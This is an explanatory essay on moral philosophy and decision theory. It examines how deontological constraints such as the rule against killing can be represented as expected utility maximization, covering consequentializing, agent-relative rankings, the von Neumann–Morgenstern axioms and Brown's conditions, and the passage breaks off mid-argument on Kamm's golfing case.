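# Representing moral constraints under risk as expected utility over outcomes that include the agent's acts

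## What is a moral constraint, and why does it seem to conflict with maximizing?

A moral constraint is a rule against a type of act that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches of the same rule. The usual example is the rule against killing innocent people. Many people think it wrong to kill one innocent person even if doing so would prevent several other such killings. Philosophers call theories with such rules deontological and contrast them with consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome. Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice for an agent who does not know what her acts will bring about. She gives each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability, and chooses the act with the highest total. This resembles consequentialism with probabilities added, so anyone who accepts a constraint seems to have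 to give up the standard theory of choice under risk.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar suspects that this resemblance explains why deontologists have been slow to work out what constraints require under risk. Engineers already use decision theory to build artificial agents, and he worries that if nobody develops a deontological version of it, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists".

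### One killing against five

Suppose that five people are each about to murder a different innocent victim. An agent can prevent all five murders, but only by killing a sixth innocent person herself. How the killing would stop the murders does not matter. *The Cost of Constraints* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2021), a blog excerpt from a paper in progress, uses this example and calls the two outcomes Five Killings and One Killing to Prevent Five.

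The conflict appears once everyone must rank outcomes the same way. Philosophers call this kind of value agent-neutral, meaning that a better outcome is better from everyone's point of view, whoever brings it about. Other things being equal, five killings are worse than one, so the outcome in which the agent kills one person to prevent five killings ranks above the outcome in which she does nothing. If the right act is the one with the best available outcome, she must kill, which the constraint forbids.

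Maximizing still conflicts with the constraint if the agent counts rights violations instead of deaths. In 1974, Robert Nozick discussed a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats respect for rights as the good to maximize. Under this theory, the agent would still have to kill, because one violation is fewer than five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), such a theory remains consequentialist because the rightness of an act depends on how much of the good it produces.

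Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traced the puzzle to a conception of rationality that people use well beyond ethics. On this conception, which he called maximizing rationality, if you want to achieve a goal and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to take the better option. A theory with constraints seems to violate this principle because it treats killings as undesirable but forbids killing even when it would result in the fewest killings. This can seem odd even to people who aren't consequentialists.

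Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by questioning the phrase "better state of affairs". A rescuer who can ride out to a small group or a large one may sensibly call saving the larger group better, because she is free to act on benevolence. But where justice forbids an act, Foot argued, the claim that the act would lead to a better state of affairs has no clear sense in ordinary moral thought. Scheffler replied that people with no consequentialist theory feel torn when violating someone's rights would, in a particular case, produce better results on the whole, and that they understand one another when they describe the dilemma in those words. His stronger point was that the puzzle remains without the phrase. It needs only the fact that fewer violations will occur if the agent acts one way, and the thought that it is preferable for none to occur than for any to occur, which a defender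 of constraints will find hard to give up.

A more radical reply denies that wrongs add up, because no single person suffers the sum of wrongs to different victims. But by the same reasoning harms do not add up either, so the defender must give up the ordinary judgement that it is better to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one.

Egoism suggests a different way to resolve the paradox. An egoist can consistently pursue her own advantage even when this leaves fewer people able to pursue theirs, because egoism gives each person her own goal and no common goal that she could be thwarting. A defender of constraints could likewise give each agent the goal of not committing violations herself. Value would then be agent-relative, meaning that the ranking of outcomes may differ between agents, so that my killing someone ranks lower for me than your killing someone does. Lazar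 prefers a solution of this kind, stated in terms of reasons that have special force for particular agents.

Scheffler argued that defenders of constraints also believe violations are objectionable from a standpoint wider than the agent's own interests. Without that belief, they cannot explain why a person should keep a constraint when breaking it would benefit her. But if this objectionableness is the only reason for the constraint, the agent's private goal derives from the common one, and it makes no sense to put the private goal first. The defender therefore needs a further reason. Scheffler wrote that he could not see how to make a convincing case for one, though he left open that there is more to rationality than maximizing. His objection concerns what could justify an agent-relative ranking, not whether such a ranking can yield the right verdicts.

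### Choosing under risk

So far the agent has known exactly what her act would do, but in real choices people rarely know this. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, yet hardly anyone thinks the constraint against killing forbids the drive. A violation is an act that actually breaks a constraint, while risk imposition is exposing someone to a chance of a violation, whether or not the violation happens.

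Decision theorists divide a risky choice into parts. An act is something the agent has it in her control to do. A state is a way the world might be that she does not control and may be unsure about: Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, takes the example of someone wondering whether to live on a boat for a year, for whom the boat's being seaworthy is a state. An outcome is what happens if the agent performs a given act in a given state. Lazar includes in it the full history of the world, and in particular the fact that the agent performed that act. An act's prospect consists of its possible outcomes together with their probabilities. Utility is a number attached to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers or has more reason to bring about. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

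EU(act) = Σ probability(outcome) × utility(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens its argument with Frank Jackson's case of the physician Jill, which shows why we should weigh outcomes in this way instead of choosing the act most likely to be best. Drug A will relieve a patient's minor skin complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure has a utility of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

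The same method applies to the five murders. Suppose the agent can stop all five murderers by wrecking a bridge on their route, but with probability p an innocent person is asleep under it and will die. Each life saved counts as 1, and the agent's own killing of an innocent person counts as −1000, which includes the victim's death. The outcome in which the agent does nothing has value 0.

| | Nobody under the bridge (probability 1 − p) | Someone under the bridge (probability p) |
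|---|---|---|
| Wreck the bridge | Five saved, no killing by the agent: 5 | Five saved, the agent has killed: 5 − 1000 = −995 |
| Do nothing | Five murders, none by the agent: 0 | Five murders, none by the agent: 0 |

The expected utility of wrecking the bridge is (1 − p) × 5 + p × (−995) = 5 − 1000p. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent may wreck the bridge as long as p is at most 0.005 (one in 200). The act is worth 4 at a risk of one in 1,000, −5 at one in 100, and −995 if the killing is certain. If the sixth victim's death counted like any other, the act would be worth 5 − p, which never falls below 4, and the agent would be required to wreck the bridge however likely the death.

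So a maximizing rule can forbid the killing, given a suitable scale. It does this by attaching the −1000 to the agent's own killing and not to killings in general, a kind of rewriting that philosophers call consequentializing. The permitted risk also depends on the stakes. If the act saved ten people, the limit would be one in a hundred. Someone who instead proposed one fixed ceiling on the chance of killing would have to explain why it was 0.1 per cent and not 0.2.

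The figures represent a constraint that is strong but not absolute, since killing one person for certain would be worth it to save more than a thousand. An absolute constraint needs a different scale, for instance one on which the total value of lives saved can never exceed some limit. The figures also count an unintended death under the bridge as a violation. Deontologists who think wrongdoing depends on what an agent intends would disagree, because on their view good consequences may justify an act that merely risks a death.

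### The four axioms

The best-known argument that an agent should weigh risks by this formula starts from her preferences between prospects and requires only that they be consistent with one another. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four conditions on these preferences entail expected utility theory, and *Money-Pump Arguments* argues at length that rationality requires all four. Such conditions, or axioms, go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their version in 1944.

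*Completeness* requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent who can neither rank a killing against the destruction of a national park nor call them equally bad violates this axiom.

*Transitivity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Suppose an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. Her preferences are circular, so a dean who charged her $20 for each swap could lead her back to the contract she started with, $60 poorer. Defenders of the axioms generalize this trick, called a money pump, to argue against violating them.

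*Independence.* If she prefers A to B, then she prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to a gamble that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise. An agent who would rather save five people than four should prefer a coin toss that saves five on heads to one that saves four on heads, if tails has the same result in both.

*Continuity* requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B. On the bridge, A is saving the five without killing anyone, B is doing nothing, and C is saving the five and killing the sleeper. Continuity therefore requires her to take a small enough risk of killing the sleeper and refuse a large enough one. An agent who would refuse any chance of killing, however tiny, violates continuity.

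Constraints therefore fit poorly with some of the axioms, and Lazar doubts that deontologists can accept them all. Against transitivity, he cites a case from Frances Kamm. You may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at high personal risk, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment. The case is evidence against treating a theory's permissions as a ranking. It does not show that a person facing the three options has circular preferences, since she may be permitted to act on a ranking that morality does not require.

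Lazar himself is more favourable to the completeness axiom. He argues that if killing someone were incomparable with preserving a park, then a tiny chance of killing someone would also be incomparable with preserving the park. Almost every choice carries some such chance, so agents could hardly ever choose rationally.

### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy their axioms, there is a utility function such that she ranks one prospect at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, just as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the idea to agents who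 are not given the probabilities. His theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences between acts.

The bridge case shows where the numbers come from. The best of its three outcomes, five saved and no killing, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, five saved and the sleeper killed, gets 0. The utility of doing nothing is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between doing nothing and taking a gamble with only the best and worst outcomes. If she accepts a risk of up to 0.005, that probability is 0.995. Multiplying all three utilities by 1000 and subtracting 995 gives the earlier scale of 5, 0 and −995. An observer who knew only which risks the agent would accept, and that she counts each life saved as 1, could work out the figure of −1000.

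She need not have any such figure in mind, because the theorem concerns the pattern of her preferences and not how she arrives at them. Thoma accordingly distinguishes using expected utility theory as a standard for judging choices from using it as a method for making them. An agent may meet the standard by following simple rules of thumb, without multiplying probabilities by utilities. Her preferences also do not determine her beliefs or the rule she follows. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak cites an example by Lyle Zynda in which an agent has the same preferences as someone who maximizes expected utility, even though her beliefs break the rules of probability and she follows a different rule.

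Philosophers disagree about what utility is in light of this result. On the view Buchak calls constructivism, preferences come first and define the utility function. Some constructivists think the function also corresponds to something in the agent's mind, such as the strength of her desires. Others, the formalists, treat it as only a convenient summary of her preferences, so for them "maximize expected utility" can only mean "have preferences that obey the axioms". On the rival view, utility exists independently of preferences, which only provide evidence about it. A moral version of this view takes utility to measure how strongly reasons support an outcome, and Lazar adopts a measure of this sort.

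For a formalist, the −1000 records that the agent refuses to impose a risk above one in 200 when five lives are at stake. It cannot explain or justify the refusal. Lazar objects that such a theory gives no guidance, since it cannot identify the option with the highest expected utility until the agent has chosen, and that a moral monster can satisfy the axioms as well as anyone else. If the −1000 instead measures the strength of the reasons against killing, it can help explain why she should refuse, but the figure then needs a moral defense, and the theorem does not help with that.

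The theorem also doesn't show that the utilities it yields match such a measure. Suppose someone judges a killing to be exactly a thousand times as bad as the loss of one life she could have saved, but still refuses the bridge at a risk of one in 300 because she thinks people should be especially cautious when a killing is possible. She may satisfy all four axioms. If she does, her utility for the killing will be below −1000, because it combines her view of how bad the killing is with her caution about risking it.

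## How can a constraint be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes?

In the bridge case, the maximizing rule could forbid the killing only because the scale assigned −1000 to the agent's own killing. How to build such a scale for any constraint is easier to see without risk, so we return to the agent who knows that she can prevent the five murders only by killing someone herself. Consequentializing a non-consequentialist theory means ranking outcomes so that the theory permits an act exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

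### The recipe

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Douglas Portmore, who is one of the method's main defenders, traces how philosophers moved from utilitarianism to rankings that can accommodate constraints. Their moves amount to a recipe:

1. Count as part of an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the fact that she performed it.
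2. Find the feature that makes the act wrong according to the original theory, and rank outcomes with that feature lower.
3. Let the ranking differ between agents, so that each agent's own violations rank lower for her than other people's violations do.

Utilitarians usually take an act's outcome to be whatever the act causes. On that view, killing the sixth person leads to one death and doing nothing leads to five, and neither outcome's description includes who killed whom. On the broader view, outcomes are act-inclusive, meaning that their descriptions include which act the agent performed. Now only the outcome of killing the sixth person includes the fact that the agent has killed someone. This doesn't yet change any verdict, because a fuller description does not by itself make an outcome rank lower.

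Suppose next that every killing makes an outcome worse, whoever commits it. A death from natural causes lowers the outcome's value by 1, and a killing lowers it by w, which includes the victim's death. If w is 10, the agent may not kill one person to save five from drowning, because 10 is more than 5. But in the case of the five murderers, this ranking still requires her to kill, as Nozick's utilitarianism of rights did, because 5w is greater than w however large w is.

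The verdict changes only when the ranking becomes agent-relative. Let a killing by the agent have disvalue v and a killing by anyone else have disvalue w. She should then refrain from killing whenever v is greater than 5w. The figures from the bridge case, v = 1000 and w = 1, meet this condition.

Could a single ranking that everyone shares do the same work? Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, sets out a case from Mark Schroeder that shows the difficulty. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill one innocent person, and if any of them holds back, the other two will each kill someone. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans kills, FJ for the outcome in which Franz and Jens kill, and so on. The constraint forbids Hans to kill, so FJ must rank above H. It also forbids Jens to kill, so HF must rank above J. Now assume that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse,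 so that H ranks above HF and J ranks above FJ. Then:

- from Hans's choice, FJ > H > HF
- from Jens's choice, HF > J > FJ

FJ ranks above HF and HF ranks above FJ, which is a contradiction if both claims describe the same ranking. The contradiction disappears if each man has his own ranking.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed rankings of this kind in the early 1980s. He called them evaluator-relative because they depend on who is evaluating. He also wanted rights violations to count in the ranking of outcomes, and later used the name "comprehensive outcome" for an outcome that includes the process of choice as well as the end result. Portmore uses a simple case to show why an agent's ranking might differ from a bystander's. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe does,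 because he has a special responsibility to keep his own promises and no such responsibility to make sure others keep theirs.

In 1993 James Dreier extended the recipe to any given theory by building into the consequences whatever features of acts the theory treats as relevant. For an absolute constraint, he gave the agent's violation a penalty that takes priority over every other consideration. In 2011 he argued that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about the status of every act. Jennie Louise had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. She thought the question of whether value is neutral or relative had replaced the question of whether to be a consequentialist.

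The most mechanical version of the recipe, which Portmore calls the Footian Procedure after Philippa Foot, uses the original theory's verdicts to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. If some permitted acts are morally better than others according to the theory, their outcomes rank higher by a corresponding amount. The new ranking is guaranteed to give the same verdicts as long as the theory's comparisons between acts can form a transitive ranking, which they can't if they run in a circle.

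### Doing without agent-relative value

The contradiction about Hans, Franz and Jens depends on the assumption that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse. Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty have each described rankings that violate it. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, suggests that a defender of constraints may well think a bystander should want you not to kill one person to prevent two murders, and should stop you if she can. She would have no objection if constraints were only about each agent's own conduct. On this defender's view, everyone could share the aim that nobody kill to prevent more killings by others. This also answers the complaint that constraints reflect a concern for keeping one's own hands clean.

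Dougherty turns the shared aim into a ranking. On this ranking, if one killing would prevent two others, the outcome with one killing is worse from everyone's point of view than the outcome with two. Someone who always brought about the best-ranked outcome would therefore refuse to kill. Dougherty offers the ranking as a counterexample to the textbook claim that consequentialists and deontologists must disagree about such cases. He says he does not think the ranking is correct, but he does not find it "off the wall" either.

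Setiya defends such a view in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018). According to the blog post *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), he defines consequentialism as the view that you should perform one of the acts whose consequences you should prefer, and that everyone in the situation should prefer the same consequences. He argues that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. He explains why one killing can be worse than five by looking at how the events unfold. He thinks five people who will die unless someone kills a sixth to save them are already in as bad a situation as five people who will simply die, so killing the sixth only makes things worse.

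In another post, *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Richard Chappell agrees that Setiya has captured what commonsense morality implies, but argues that the resulting ranking is implausible because the more good a killing would do, the worse it has to be. Let an ordinary killing have a badness of 1. Killing one person to prevent five ordinary killings must then have a badness above 5. Suppose five people are each about to kill someone for this reason, and one further killing would stop them all and also save everyone they meant to save. The constraint forbids that killing too, so its badness must exceed 25. If the same situation arises one level up, the badness must exceed 125.

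A commenter suggested that Setiya could treat one killing to prevent five as on a par with six killings, since on his account saving the five this way does not undo the harm of the threat against them. Chappell found this reading plausible but replied that an attempted murder is normally much better than a successful one. If the five survive, it is hard to see what could make the outcome as bad as if they had died, except the new killing. Another commenter defended Setiya, arguing that the ranking sounds odd only if we assume that an outcome's value depends on the values of its parts. We can drop that assumption, but then we can't explain the ranking by adding up what is good and bad in each outcome.

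An agent-relative ranking avoids the escalation because it counts other people's killings as just as bad as usual, whatever their motive. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, raises another objection to the shared ranking. Other things being equal, each of us ought to prefer that someone else break a promise than that we break our own, and he notes that even Setiya suggests this. Cox and Hammerton, in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), also argue that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints.

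Howard defends a different agent-neutral view, on which an outcome's value can depend on how it appears to the agent. Lois Lane may rank "Superman comes to help" above "Clark Kent comes to help" although they are the same man. Similarly, Franz may rank "I kill" below "Franz kills", and the same standard applies to everyone who thinks of their own killings in the first person. This view avoids agent-relative value, but only by treating two descriptions of one event as different outcomes.

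### Theories that resist the recipe

Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the recipe does not work for every conceivable moral theory. If it did, calling an act the one with the best outcome would mean only that the act was right. Brown tries to make consequentializing as easy as possible. He uses "the good" to mean whatever agents ought to maximize, and he requires the ranking to match a theory's verdicts but not to explain them. A moral theory then counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds on which an act is right just when its outcome ranks at least as high as the outcome of every alternative. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions.

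| Condition | Choice that breaks it | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality: which options are right does not depend on who is choosing | X: only Hans violates a right. Y: only Jens violates a right. | Hans must choose Y, and Jens must choose X |
| No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right | X: violate one person's right. Y: violate another person's right. There is no third option. | If every violation is absolutely forbidden, both are wrong |
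| Dominance: if X is right and Y wrong in one choice, then Y is wrong in every choice that includes X | An option is right if it has at least 80 per cent of the well-being of every alternative. First choice: X 100, Y 80, Z 120. Second choice: X 100, Y 80, W 60. | In the first choice X is right and Y is wrong. In the second both are right |

Brown builds the ranking out of choices between two options. Y ranks at least as high as X if the agent may choose Y when only X and Y are available. Since there are no dilemmas, any two outcomes are comparable. Suppose the ranking were not transitive, so that she may choose Y over X and Z over Y, but may not choose Z over X. By dominance, Z is wrong when all three are available. Y must then be wrong too, because if it were right, dominance would make Z wrong in a choice against Y alone, where we assumed she may choose Z. By the same reasoning, X must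 be wrong, because otherwise Y would be wrong in a choice against X alone, where we assumed she may choose Y. The agent would then have no right option, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

Brown uses agent neutrality only at the end of this argument, to extend one agent's ranking to everyone else. A theory that meets the other two conditions therefore still gives each agent her own ranking, which the recipe needs to represent a constraint.

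Brown does not think that this makes the theory consequentialist. He considers a ranking of pairs of a possible world and a person, so that the same world can rank differently for Hans and for Jens. The theory's verdicts determine how Hans's pairs compare with each other and how Jens's do, but not how a pair of Hans's compares with one of Jens's. Many rankings therefore fit the same verdicts, and no single one of them is "the good". This matters if consequentialism means that everyone ought to maximize the same thing. It does not prevent a ranking from representing what Hans should do, because none of his choices depends on the missing comparisons. Brown also acknowledges that agent neutrality has force only if different people can face the same set of possible worlds. If Hans and Jens could never choose the same world, the condition excludes nothing.

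An agent can usually obey one absolute constraint by doing nothing, but several absolute rules can leave her without a right option. One response is to let some outcomes be incomparable, so that neither of two violations ranks at least as high as the other. Brown rejects this response because an option is surely among the best if no other ranks above it, and any finite set of options contains at least one like that unless the ranking is circular. Martin Peterson accepts a circular ranking, on which every option ranks below some other and all are wrong. Dreier answers that moral theories with dilemmas are not plausible.

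Dominance excludes a familiar part of ordinary morality. In Kamm's golfing case, you may golf instead of saving a child, and you may save the child instead of keeping an appointment, but you may not golf instead of keeping the appointment. Brown's proof rules out this pattern, so a theory with these verdicts must either violate dominance or leave you no right option when all three are available.

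To allow permissions of this kind, consequentializers often use two rankings. One theory that Portmore describes, Schefflerian utilitarianism, permits an act unless some alternative is better both for other people and on a total in which the agent's own well-being counts ten times. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. If each person's relief is worth 1, taking the tablets scores 0 for others and 10 on the adjusted total, and giving them away scores 2 on both. Neither act scores lower on both rankings, so you may do either. Portmore counts this theory as a form of consequentialism, although he finds the multiplier of ten arbitrary. Brown holds that the recipe fails for it, since no single ranking reproduces it. An expected utility calculation needs one number for each outcome, so it cannot use a pair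 of rankings directly.

### What happens to the explanation

Whether a rewritten theory loses anything important depends on why someone rewrote it. Portmore distinguishes three motives. Earnest consequentializers, a label he borrows from Sergio Tenenbaum, want a moral theory that keeps what they find compelling in consequentialism but avoids the verdicts that make utilitarianism hard to accept. Notational consequentializers such as Dreier want to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty. Pragmatic consequentializers want to use the rewritten theory as a tool. Lazar, for example, uses the method to apply decision theory to constraints and calls his interest in it "purely instrumental".

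Brown's limits matter most to notational and pragmatic consequentializers, because they need to match the original theory's verdicts in every case. Portmore, citing Tenenbaum, points out that earnest consequentializers do not need to. Their theory has to be more plausible overall than its rivals, which is possible even if it departs from ordinary morality in a few places.

Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that the rewriting is a gimmick. If the outcome with the killing ranks low only because the killing is wrong, the ranking cannot help to show that it is wrong. Notational consequentializers can agree, since they regard both theories as versions of one view, and pragmatic consequentializers do not claim that the ranking explains anything. The charge would be serious for earnest consequentializers, but Portmore replies that they do not use the Footian Procedure. They start with judgements about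 both what an agent ought to prefer and what she ought to do, and revise them until they fit together. Suppose a theory implies that I should hand my daughter over to the police, but it seems clear that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. An earnest consequentializer has to give up one of these judgements, so the ranking is not derived only from judgements about what to do.

For constraints, Portmore bases the independent support on agents' special responsibility for their own conduct. We should blame ourselves more harshly for breaking a promise than for letting two other people break theirs. This is more than an ad hoc adjustment. But blame is usually a response to wrongdoing, so it is not clear that the point about blame is independent of the verdict that the agent acts wrongly. It also leaves unanswered much of Scheffler's question of why an agent should give priority to avoiding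 her own violations if violations are bad from everyone's standpoint.

Mark Schroeder doubts that "good relative to me" means anything. It can't mean "good for me", which describes my interests, because a theory that told everyone to pursue only what was good for them would be egoism. Critics say that we understand "good relative to me" no better than "orange relative to me". Earnest consequentializers are attracted to consequentialism by the thought that an agent may always bring about the best outcome. If the critics are right, that thought doesn't support the claim that she may bring about what is best relative to her.

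Defenders of agent-relative rankings usually say that an outcome is best relative to someone if she has most reason to prefer it. Dreier points out that it seems reasonable for me to prefer the safety of my children to the safety of yours, and for you to prefer the reverse. People can therefore understand an agent-relative ranking without any theory. But this definition also weakens the case for consequentialism. Benjamin Sachs noticed that a non-consequentialist can accept the same ranking of preferences and agree that one may always bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. Portmore therefore adds that an act is right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome. Only consequentialists accept this claim, but many philosophers do not find it compelling.

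In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder observes that Mark Schroeder's objection has less force against Dreier, who needs only to show that goodness relative to an agent is some kind of goodness, even if not the kind people find attractive. Pragmatic consequentializers can ignore the objection, since their ranking needs only to give the right verdicts.

Another objection is that the rewritten theory gives the wrong reason for its verdicts. W. D. Ross thought breaking promises is bad only because it is wrong. S. Andrew Schroeder argues that even someone drawn to consequentialism may lose something equally attractive by rewriting her theory. A contractualist, who thinks rightness depends on what people could agree to, may value that idea more than the idea of bringing about the best outcome. Kamm bases constraints on the inviolability of persons, a moral status that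 acts can disregard but cannot create or remove. A ranking that penalizes violations does not put a value on this status. The ranking can also seem implausible, because it must count a lie I tell now as many times worse than the lies other people tell.

Christopher Howard makes a similar objection. Suppose the mafia threaten to kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard argues that your reason to refuse should lie in the value of the sixth person, who is not a mere means to saving the others, but that earnest consequentializers must instead appeal to a self-indulgent preference for clean hands. Portmore answers that the victim can still explain the constraint by way of a preference. Because she is owed respect, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you do not use her as a means, and because you ought to prefer it, killing her is wrong. Portmore and his critics still dispute whether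 the preference is a necessary link, or whether the respect owed to her makes the killing wrong directly. These objections count only against earnest consequentializers, because only they use the ranking to explain why an act is right or wrong.

S. Andrew Schroeder thinks the earnest project comes down to weighing intuitions, so a non-consequentialist who finds her own explanation more attractive has no reason to give it up. He does not claim to refute the project, but he finds that it conflicts with the notational project. If the rewritten theory is merely the original in other words, as Dreier holds, it cannot also be more plausible than the original.

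Dreier's argument that the two theories are the same depends on the claim that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from that of an outcome worth choosing. S. Andrew Schroeder replies with a theory that Nozick once considered, on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but may never sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one creature can make up for a loss to another, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden ones. Someone who held this theory would have a good reason to use the word "good" for the happiness and not for the constraint. So goodness can be one of several things that make an act worth choosing, and Dreier would need a further argument to show that it is the only one.

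Pragmatic consequentializers accept losing the explanation, but S. Andrew Schroeder warns that this loss can affect people's decisions. His main example is cost-effectiveness analysis in health care. Economists can adjust it to reflect who receives the benefits, but the simplest version only adds the benefits up. Christopher Murray, who helped design a widely used measure of the burden of disease, discussed much evidence that people care about distribution but left distribution out because the evidence conflicted and its basis was contentious. Decision-makers often rely on such analyses without knowing what they omit, so the simple version can shape policy even when most people involved reject it.

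A single ranking can also hide moral distinctions. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, although the benefit is slightly too small to justify it. Many deontologists would say that she acted wrongly but produced a better outcome than if she had held back. The rewritten ranking places her act just below the permitted ones, next to a donor's failure to give quite enough to charity. S. Andrew Schroeder thinks that the two cases may call for different responses, such as different forms of punishment or restitution, and that a theorist who keeps only the final ranking is unlikely to notice this. He finds Lazar's use of the method more promising than most because it has the limited purpose of extending certain deontological theories to acts with uncertain consequences.

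## Which moral theories can be represented as maximizing expected value?

Consequentializing, as described so far, applies to an agent who knows what each of her acts would bring about. It ranks outcomes. Expected utility requires more than a ranking, because multiplying utilities by probabilities makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful.

In the bridge case, suppose wrecking the bridge has utility 5 if no one is under it and −995 if someone is, and not wrecking it has utility 0. The agent may then wreck the bridge if the probability that someone is under it is at most one in 200. Changing −995 to −1 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but raises that limit to five in six. Both scales give the same verdicts when she knows whether anyone is under the bridge, so a theory's verdicts in cases without risk don't determine what it permits under risk.

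The missing information has to come from the theory's verdicts about risky acts, but these may not fit any sensible utility function. Suppose a theory allows a rescue only if its risk of killing someone is at most one in 1,000, however many people it would save. If doing nothing has utility 0 and saving a group without killing anyone has utility u, then saving the group and killing one person must have utility −999u. Since u rises with the number of people saved, an agent who had to choose between two rescues that each killed one person would have to prefer the one that saved fewer people.

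Many philosophers nonetheless want both standard decision theory and constraints. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) discusses David Lewis, who thought rational agents maximize expected value but called consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan finds this combination strange, though not inconsistent. It implies that a person who is both rational and good always maximizes some quantity other than moral value. Nolan also cites a 2009 survey in which fewer than 24 per cent of the professional philosophers questioned accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

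### Equal steps in probability

In *Act and value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) argue that expected utility maximization can represent every deontological theory, which is one of the strongest claims in favour of combining the two. According to Lazar, their argument starts from the premise that an extra 0.01 probability of an outcome should have the same bearing on a decision whether it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. They show that if this premise is right, we are committed to maximizing expected utility.

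Suppose an act brings about outcome A with probability p and outcome B otherwise. Let v(A) and v(B) be the values of getting A and B for certain.

1. Suppose that each extra 0.01 probability of A changes the act's value by the same amount, k.
2. Going from no chance of A to certainty takes a hundred such steps, so 100k = v(A) − v(B).
3. After n steps, the act's value is v(B) + n × (v(A) − v(B))/100. Since p is n/100, this equals p × v(A) + (1 − p) × v(B), which is the act's expected value.
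4. The same reasoning works for thousandths or any finer division. If tiny changes in probability never make the value jump, the formula holds for every p.
5. If there are more than two outcomes, start with one of them certain and move probability to the others in turn. As long as the effect of each move does not depend on how the rest of the probability is spread, the changes add up to the expected value.

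In the bridge case, the premise implies that each additional percentage point of risk to the sleeper lowers the value of the act by 10, whether the risk starts at 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that equal changes in probability have equal effects on an act's value, whatever the starting probability. This premise assumes that acts already have values on a numerical scale, since otherwise we could not compare the effects of two changes in probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed only an ordering of prospects, and their independence axiom plays roughly the same role as the premise does here. Someone who thinks it matters especially to be certain of not killing will reject both the premise and the axiom. For her, reducing the risk from 0.01 to 0 is more important than reducing it from 0.5 to 0.49. Lazar accepts the conclusion about probability but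 thinks Oddie and Milne's defence of the premise, which amounts to asking how the starting point could matter, is "just table-thumping".

The argument leaves the values of the outcomes entirely open, so they must come from another source. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, cite Oddie and Milne as defending the view that a single ranking shared by all agents is enough. This view, like Dougherty's shared ranking, requires giving up the assumption that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse. In the case of Hans, Franz and Jens, each man should refuse according to a function that assigns 1 to outcomes in which two of them kill and 0 to outcomes in which only one does.

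This function wrongly implies that a bystander who could stop one of two killers by locking a door should leave it open. To correct this, we must distinguish an outcome in which there is one killing, committed to prevent two others, from an outcome in which there is only one killing because someone locked a door. A shared value function is therefore possible if outcomes can include enough detail about how they came about.

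### Permission to do less than the best

Lazar objects that Oddie and Milne are wrong about deontological theories in general because most such theories permit people to do less than the best. In his example, someone has the last ticket to a play that a friend would enjoy somewhat more than she would. Deontologists think she may keep the ticket or give it away. If a single number measured the support for each option, she could be free to do either only if the two numbers were equal. A slight increase in the friend's enjoyment would then oblige her to give the ticket away.

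The objection becomes sharper with Kamm's golfing case. If an act is permissible exactly when no alternative has higher expected utility, the permissions to golf rather than attempt the rescue, and to attempt the rescue rather than keep the appointment, imply:

EU(golf) ≥ EU(rescue) and EU(rescue) ≥ EU(appointment)

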